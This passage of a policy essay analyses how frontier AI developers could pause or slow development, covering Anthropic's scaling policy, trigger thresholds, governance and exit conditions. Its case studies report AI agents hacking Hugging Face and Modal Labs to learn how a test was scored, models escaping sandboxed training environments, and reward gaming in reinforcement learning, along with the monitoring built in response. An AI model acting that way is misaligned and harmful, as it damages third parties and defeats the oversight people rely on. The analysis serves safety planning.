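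Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Formal models only partly support this argument. In Gan's scenario, for example, one company slowing alone still lowered the risk. A lone pause makes the world less safe only if rivals are considerably more careless than the developer that pauses, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of whether they are.

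Anthropic also doubted that it could build the safeguards for later models alone. It cited the highest security standard set by RAND, an American research institute. That standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND had called it "currently not possible" and expected that meeting it would require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to stop until it met such a standard would be promising to stop indefinitely. Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so that they would be easy to comply with, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

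Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it was unsure whether models had reached one, which weakened its case. Meanwhile, American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He also asks how far the company had broken promises and how far it had benefited from people who relied on them. The criticism is serious because a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it under pressure. Karnofsky considers the earlier specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. Anthropic now publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but says the goals are "not hard commitments".

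Version 3 also added duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power over the board, must approve the report. The new policy is probably a more accurate guide to what Anthropic would do, but it is much weaker as a way to stop the company.

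### What Anthropic promises if it leads or if rivals match it

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

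| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge | Yes, as needed, until it does |
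| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead would rarely apply at present. By Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so clear evidence that nobody else is close would be hard to find. A delay would also shrink the lead that justified it. If Anthropic were six months ahead and considered a three-month lead significant, it would have to wait at most about three months. The policy doesn't define a significant lead, so the company would decide what counts as one when the time came.

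Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if all of them are careful, so a single competitor with poor safeguards, or one too secretive for Anthropic to judge, removes the obligation. The promise also requires Anthropic to be as careful as the others, not to stop if they stop. Two companies with equally strong safeguards could both keep accelerating without breaking it.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one rival has weak safeguards, which is where race pressure is strongest. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. That leaves it free to do the right thing, but rivals and governments can't rely on that statement when they plan.

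A planner could fill part of this gap by adding a promise that applies when the race is close. For example, a company could commit to a fixed delay of a few weeks while it invites named rivals to join, and to a longer delay if they accept. The company would then know in advance how much time it would lose if they refused.

### Competitor clauses elsewhere, and the law

Other developers have similar escape clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's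 Frontier Safety Framework was looser. It treated some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's conditions are the most useful to copy. They require a company to stay more protective than its rival, which limits how far each company can lower its safeguards in response to another, and to acknowledge the change publicly, which warns everyone else.

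The same OpenAI framework included a trigger based on the rate of progress. If AI produced a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is much lower, at double the earlier rate, but crossing it does not trigger a halt.

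Anthropic says frameworks like these informed early laws, including California's SB 53 and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The European code of July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed, has a stronger rule about stopping than SB 53. Signatories agree to set criteria for acceptable risk, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks meet those criteria. This duty applies even if a rival is reckless. However, each company writes its own criteria, so a company determined to continue could make them easy to meet.

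California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain any material change within 30 days and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law doesn't require a developer to include a trigger for slowing down, or to stop. But if a company publishes a trigger, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for not following it, which may encourage companies to write vague ones. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California can't necessarily enforce every promise in that policy.

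### A trigger worked through: doubled AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a useful example because the company has declared the threshold met. Anthropic took several attempts to define it. In February 2026 the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities overall.

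Under version 3.4, a company whose models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would one with a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- The company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
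- AI doing the research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The July revision also clarified that a company has not met the threshold if AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged.

Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling each year's gain, because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient at using it, for a ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

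Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, a company needs nine times the labour to triple output with the same computing power. Cotra's rough estimate of the actual speed-up in labour is higher, at tenfold, partly because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, without access to the redacted evidence.

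By the same arithmetic, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth. The interpretation Anthropic ruled out in April would therefore have been a far more sensitive trigger.

In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging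 Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

A broader METR assessment, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The public part of the evidence uses an internal version of Epoch AI's capability score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the underlying rate hasn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when the score includes models that Anthropic hasn't released publicly.

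Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continuing speed-up. Race pressure makes such evidence harder to share, because the evidence that would justify a slowdown may also help rivals go faster.

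The range matters as much as the central estimate. If Anthropic had promised to act once it could no longer rule out a doubling, the trigger would have fired by August at the latest. If it had promised to act only once the low end of the range reached 2, it would still not have had to act in November. A numerical trigger should therefore specify whether it applies to the low end, the central estimate or the high end.

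Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, over which the company changed its position. The first, on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added that this had already happened and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than its current ones. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

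Letting expectations count toward the trigger was sensible because benchmarks measure research that has already happened. If research doubles in speed and a company takes three months to notice, it will already have made what used to be six months of progress. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

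### What followed from the declaration

Once it reached the threshold, Anthropic's plan called for several measures:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats, including misconduct by staff or by AI systems;
- systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, using tests that try to fool the company's own auditing methods;
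- an internal team or system that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders whom it pays to look for them;
- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

The policy did not require Anthropic to slow down. Under the far stricter industry recommendations for the same threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves and malicious insiders could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic had not unconditionally promised to follow those recommendations. It had promised to delay if it had a clear lead, but only if there was also clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point. Anthropic voluntarily postponed a training run by six weeks at the end of November.

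Some of the measures were already under way and at least one was complete. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished its internal system for finding weaknesses on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration, and compared it with paid outsiders on safeguards against biological weapons. This work is valuable but does little about the danger of AI research moving too fast for people to follow. The logging and behavioural assessments are more relevant to that danger, but they only help staff notice a problem. The trigger had a measurement and an owner, but the action that followed would not have gained any time.

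### The incentive not to declare a threshold

The more a developer stands to lose by declaring that a threshold has been reached, the stronger its incentive to conclude that it hasn't. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the people who defined the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results worked for the company that would have to stop. This conflict of interest matters even if everyone involved is honest, because when evidence is ambiguous, an honest person can keep finding reasons to wait for one more test.

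In a forum discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant complained that under version 2 of the policy, the chief executive has a huge incentive to deploy because holding back might endanger the company. Another replied that the chief executive only approves or rejects a written case that a model falls short of a threshold. A written case makes a bad decision easier to spot, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

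Anthropic's record is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove bad faith. In May 2025 it changed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and activated the safeguards at that level the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant dangers came mainly from elsewhere. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. METR (2026) reviewed that month's Risk Report and concluded that it did not adequately support its finding of low risk from automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that research could speed up greatly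 before it was fully automated.

However, Anthropic applied its stricter biological safeguards in 2025 without proof that its models needed them, and it declared the research threshold in November 2026 based on a forecast. The company described the costs of the first decision as reasonable, and no halt followed the second. Companies seem more willing to declare a threshold when the consequences are manageable. Legal risk may also have influenced the November declaration, which appeared in a prospectus, where misleading statements can make a company liable to investors.

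In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that any leading developer that crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would prefer that the developer honour it anyway. Anthropic had not changed the threshold in question by 2 December.

A planner can't remove the incentive, but can weaken it by replacing one trigger that requires a large sacrifice with several that require smaller ones. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, may be sensible. For example, when the best estimate of acceleration reaches a factor of 1.5, a company could give outside evaluators its full data and finish its plan for a slowdown. When the evaluators can no longer rule out a factor of 2, it could stop using its newest model for capability research for a fixed number of weeks. The evaluators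 should make both judgements, since they lose nothing if the company has to wait.

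## Choosing what to stop, for how long, and when to resume

A trigger gains time only if some work stops when it is met. A project should choose that work in advance, because the obvious candidate, the next big training run, may account for surprisingly little of the project's progress.

### What each kind of halt delays

| What stops | What continues | What it delays | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
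| Pretraining the next model | Research, further training, sales | The next generation of models | Chips reserved for the run need other work |
| Further training (post-training) | Pretraining, research on methods | New skills, especially as agents | Products fall behind rivals' within weeks or months |
| Using a new model for AI research | Research with the previous model | The speed-up the new model would bring | Slower research, but little lost revenue |
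| Release | All internal work | Misuse by the public | Sales |
| All large experiments | Small-scale and theoretical work, sales | New methods as well as new models | A large part of the lead |

The best choice of what to stop depends on the danger. If leaders fear that spies will steal the next model, they should postpone pretraining so that there are no new weights to steal. That would do little about agents that misbehave during post-training, because those agents run on a model the company already has. If leaders worry that AI research is advancing faster than humans can understand it, they should keep new models out of that research.

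A project can also shrink an activity without stopping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power from capability research to serving customers and safety work, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Their illustrative company starts with 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research and 19 per cent on serving customers. One possible reallocation changes these shares to 19 and 51 per cent. This costs less than leaving chips idle because serving customers brings in revenue. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress they expect once AI does most AI research.

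### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents also broke into Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

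The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety group OpenAI brought in, also described the agents as chasing a score, with no longer-term scheme. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Amodei pointed out, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

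OpenAI's second reason to slow down was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It disclosed this evidence on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Ten days earlier, The Straits Times had reported in *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) that the company was pausing some internal work on Astra until it had stricter safeguards.

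The length of the pause is harder to determine. Axios reported on 30 July that Altman had described a pause in model training, while Nolan wrote in early September that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. On 23 October, the company announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The two weeks in August were therefore only part of the slowdown. Either OpenAI stopped again in the autumn, or some of this work had stayed stopped since the summer.

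OpenAI restarted after changing the conditions in which it trains models. In August it introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and to pause the work automatically if they couldn't resolve the alert in that time. By October it had also blocked internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine the software they run), reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences and then resumed.

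This is a fairly good way to end a halt, because the company tested the repair against the kind of behaviour that had caused the trouble. But containment doesn't change the agents' goals. An agent that strongly pursues a high score will still pursue it in an offline environment, and the next agent may be better at getting out.

### Anthropic's two slowdowns

Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, according to Nolan, after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation, even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

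The second slowdown, announced on 30 November, did not follow an incident. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explained that Anthropic had raised its alignment and security standard for training its next generation of models and did not yet meet it. The company therefore delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model weights better and improve the next model's alignment.

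Anthropic took three other measures:

- It paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- It moved a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety, according to RogerDearnaley's reading of the essay.
- As an experiment, it promised not to use each new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training.

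The 14-day wait is short but cleverly worded. It covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), so safety researchers can apparently use the new model straight away and get a two-week head start. The weakness is that the two kinds of research overlap. For example, a better tool for finding bugs in training code helps both.

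Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pretraining delay changed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. Giving embedded evaluators the training calendar before any delay would be a better safeguard, because they could compare it with what happens. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators.

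### Why six weeks became two or three days

Using a simulation of AI progress, the AI Futures Project estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the simulation, a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. Research improves these methods, and more people, more computing power for experiments and better AI assistants speed up the research. Better methods in turn produce better assistants. The forecasters estimate a measure's effect by comparing when AI reaches a milestone with and without that measure. They report the median because the results vary widely with the assumptions.

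Postponing pretraining leaves most of this loop running, because researchers keep improving their methods with the assistants they have. The run that starts in January therefore uses better methods than one started in November would have, and makes up much of the lost progress. Two to three days is about 5 to 7 per cent of a six-week delay.

Waiting before using each new model for research slows the loop itself every time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's latest model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

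| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The middle columns give Lifland's medians, and those for the longer wait cover the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests as an initial legal speed limit. The final column is from Gould and Bostock. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other because both use the same project's modelling. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement.

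The delays grow at later milestones because progress is faster by then, so a model that is 14 days out of date is further behind the newest one. They are still modest because researchers always have a good assistant. Häggström, who thinks the 14-day offer is hopelessly inadequate, supposes there might be six more generations of Claude before the critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks if all research stopped during each one, but research continues, and the simulated delay is less than half as long.

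All these estimates depend on how much AI contributes to AI research. If AI assistants add little, the 14-day wait would achieve less than the table suggests. If progress depends more on large training runs than the model assumes, the postponed run would matter more.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

A planner can do a rough version of this calculation by hand:

net delay = length of halt × share of progress that the halted work supplies − later catch-up

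The figures below are invented for illustration. A project is 90 days ahead of its closest rival and considers a 60-day halt.

| | Halt pretraining only | Halt all large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of progress it supplies | 30% | 80% |
| Progress lost during the halt | 18 days | 48 days |
| Later catch-up | 10 days | 12 days |
| Net delay | 8 days | 36 days |
| Lead left, if the rival's speed is unchanged | 82 days | 54 days |

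The last row may be too pessimistic if the rival depends on copying the leader, as *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also points out. If a quarter of the rival's progress depends on the leader's, a 36-day delay to the leader would delay the rival by 9 days and reduce the lead by 27 days, to 63.

Each activity's share of progress is the hardest number to estimate, and the shares can't just be added together because the activities affect each other. Stopping pretraining, for example, also makes some post-training research less useful because researchers have no new model to try it on. A project could roughly estimate the shares by checking how much of its improvement over the last year came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. It should then try a range of shares and check whether it would keep its lead in the worst case. The halt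 will also cost money, and the project may run out of money before it loses its lead.

The net delay is both the lead the project loses and the time it gains for safety work. A 60-day halt that uses up only eight days of the lead postpones dangerous capabilities by only eight days. If the safety work needs an extra month, the project must halt something that contributes more to its progress.

Some benefits of a pause don't depend on the net delay. Anthropic's postponement gave its security staff six more weeks before there would be new weights to steal, even if it delayed the final goal by only three days. Halting OpenAI's reinforcement learning kept its agents out of an environment that couldn't contain them. A project should therefore work out whether it needs more time before reaching a general level of capability or before taking one specific dangerous step.

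### Using the time

Before a project halts, it should have a written plan for using the extra time, with named staff and a share of the computing power. Otherwise, staff will spend the first weeks deciding who does what.

After an incident, staff first need to preserve the logs and work out what happened, because a restart could overwrite the evidence or repeat the accident. They can then repair the environment, attack the repaired version and check other models for the same behaviour. OpenAI's August plan also included more alignment research and more monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Both companies traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning tasks, which had rewarded models for succeeding by illegitimate means. A halt is a good time to fix those tasks, because training would otherwise reward the same behaviour when it resumes.

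Reassigning staff is harder than reassigning chips. Anthropic had been shifting about 150 product engineers to security since April, so they were already working there when it paused training that summer. A company that waits until the halt to reassign people will spend much of a six-week delay training them for their new jobs.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He also wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable instead of improvised. The new monitoring supports his point about preventative controls, because an alert within 30 minutes may limit the damage but still leaves a fast agent time to do a lot.

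### Writing exit conditions

An exit condition is what must be true before the halted work resumes. Without one, a halt tends to end when its supporters give in to persistent pressure from people who want to resume.

The simplest exit condition is a date. Rivals and investors can understand it, and it limits how much of its lead a project can lose. But the safety work may not be finished by then. Anthropic avoided this problem by setting a minimum delay of six weeks that it could extend. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as willing to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That is better than a fixed date, but "satisfied" is undefined, so whoever judges the progress in January will set the standard.

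Anthropic set a more exact test in February 2026, when it required its planned internal system for finding weaknesses to match or exceed the combined findings of all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and a written report would compare the results. A project could write an exit condition in the same form, with a result, a benchmark and a date.

Here is an invented example for a halt like OpenAI's:

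- Reinforcement learning resumes when outside testers, using the company's strongest model, have spent two weeks trying to reach the internet from the training environment and failed.
- The monitoring system must also catch at least 95 of 100 staged escape attempts.
- If the project misses either target by 1 March, the halt continues and the board reviews it every two weeks.
- Training restarts with a tenth of the usual number of agents, and returns to full scale after a month without a serious incident.

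The rule for when to resume matters most under race pressure. If work resumes by default on 1 March, people who want more time must win an argument while rivals are gaining on them. The people who want to resume must produce the evidence for doing so if the halt continues by default.

A precise condition can still be a poor one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits to their models' perplexity and keep to them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so more capable models usually have lower scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that other proposals are better. Developers could game the limit, for example by building an extremely capable model that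 never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly. Pachocki notes that the limit would also miss advances made after pretraining. The milestone for lifting the limit still has to be specified, which is probably the harder part of the proposal.

A US pause on research into dangerous viruses is a precedent for a halt that ended in a review process. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, later let ten of them continue.

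The government tied the end of the pause to a new policy for funding such work rather than to a fixed date, and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The NIH lifted the pause that December, after 38 months, when its parent department adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them.

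The work resumed case by case, subject to a new review, so nobody had to prove that the research was safe in general, which might have been impossible. An AI project could likewise make each large training run after a halt depend on a review, instead of returning to normal. But completing a review process is a weaker condition for ending a halt than reducing the danger, and critics complained that the new review panel worked in secret. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

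An AI company would also struggle to copy the virologists' timetable. The US government funded much of their research and could withhold the money, and they weren't about to lose a huge market to a rival. A company with a lead of a few months can't wait three years for a policy. It should design the review before the halt and carry out the first one during it.

### Stored-up computing power and progress

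Critics of halts worry about an "overhang". New chips and research ideas accumulate during a halt, so a project can make a large jump when it resumes training. Without the halt, people would have seen several intermediate models and learned from each.

The critics are largely right about a halt that covers only pretraining. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that postponing pretraining for six weeks would lose almost no progress. A halt that covers only releases stores up even more progress, because the company keeps improving its models in private and the public then gets several months of improvements at once.

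The objection is weaker when the halt also covers research, because developers can't stockpile discoveries they haven't made. Chips still accumulate, and Larsen and Dean's reallocation doesn't prevent this, since a company could move computing power back from customers to research quite quickly. But catching up normally returns a project only to the schedule it would have followed anyway, so the added danger comes from the faster progress during the catch-up.

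A project can limit the jump in capability after a pause by making gradual scaling a condition of resuming. It could first train a model only modestly stronger than its last, test it, and then move to the next size. Because the project would catch up less this way, the planner should lower the estimate of catch-up and expect to lose more of the lead.

### Spending the lead now or saving it

Even someone who favours a halt may want to wait, because a lead of a few months allows only one substantial halt, and later models will be more dangerous and more informative. If researchers can learn far more from today's models than they could from those of 2023, as Amodei argues, they should learn even more from next year's. Next year's models may also do much of the safety research, in which case each month of a halt would achieve more.

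A company that saves its lead to use for safety work later may lose it first, because a rival could catch up through a discovery or a theft. Nor will anyone know which moment is the last good one to pause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is even roughly right, a company saving its lead for 2028 may never get to use it. Having later models do the safety research also requires trusting them when trust is hardest to justify.

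A project can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by separating the safety work it can do now from the work that needs a stronger model. Protecting weights, isolating training environments and building monitoring systems can start now but take months, so it makes sense to do them first, with a short halt if they would otherwise come too late. Testing whether a particular model is deceiving its developers has to wait until that model exists, so the project should keep enough of its lead to halt for those tests. It should recalculate its remaining lead whenever a rival releases a new model.

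## Deciding who can order a halt

A halt starts when somebody orders it and the people running the computers obey. The legal authority to give that order usually comes from a company's charter or a statute. Even with that authority, a halt may not last if engineers don't comply, the people who ordered it lose their positions, or someone else can carry on with the same technology.

OpenAI's board had full legal authority over its chief executive in November 2023, but it lost a dispute with him within days. Conversely, a few dozen senior engineers with no legal authority could probably stop a training run by refusing to work on it. A planner therefore needs to know both who could order a halt and who could reverse it.

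### Trustworthy command and closed results

Yudkowsky's 2017 list of requirements includes "trustworthy command", which means that the people in charge have legal and practical control of the technology and would use it for the common good. It also includes "research closure", which means that the project can keep its results to itself. Without closure, an engineer who disagrees with a halt can take the key method to a rival, and in that case the order slows one project and speeds up another. MIRI believed in 2017 that no project met all its conditions, according to a strategy summary quoted in the comments on the list.

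A project can't keep everything secret, because people remember what they have learned. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and created one of its strongest competitors. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the people in command deserve trust. A project can reduce this problem by hiding how its methods work while letting evaluators see how capable its models are and whether a run has stopped.

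### Stopping a run from below or above

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out pause protocols for a hypothetical project under the direct control of the US government. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking.

Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could halt the training run by contacting one designated person, who would carry out the stop. Senior staff would take turns in this post, and whoever held it would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee who raised the alarm might have an hour to write a justification. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether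 to resume.

The President could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. For security, the data centre would have no outside network connection, so the President would have to go through the same designated person. This makes one person essential to every halt, so a real project would want a deputy on every shift.

Other industries already let junior staff stop work or question their superiors' decisions. Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord that stops the production line, and airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains after several fatal accidents in the 1970s.

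The main objection to letting staff pause a run immediately is that a foreign agent, or an employee who opposed the project, could keep stopping it under the guise of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, with a quick review, but regards letting them pause it immediately as more cautious because a dangerous model might do irreversible harm during the review. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage from sabotage.

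Honest mistakes seem to cause little delay. If 50 people each stop a run by mistake once a year, and each stop takes four hours including the restart, the project loses 200 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 2.3 per cent. Even a company in a close race could tolerate that. A halt lasting weeks is much more disruptive, and no junior employee can order one.

### Voting to continue instead of voting to stop

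For longer halts, Hastings-Woodhouse relies on checkpoints. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each model before pretraining, before post-training, before internal use, and whenever staff wanted to give it more access to systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Without one, the project could not proceed past that checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write watertight safety cases for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

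Whether a board must vote to stop or vote to continue can decide the outcome. Suppose that on a board of seven, two directors think a model is dangerous, two think it is safe, and three are unsure and abstain. The work continues if stopping requires four votes, but it stops if continuing requires a two-thirds majority, which is five votes. Race pressure tends to produce this kind of split, because the evidence is incomplete and nobody wants to be responsible for losing the lead.

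A private company could write the same rule into its charter, but it would still need directors who can judge a safety case and can't easily be replaced by the people who want to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would consist of civilian technical experts with authority from an act of Congress, whereas company directors answer to whoever elects them.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

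In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

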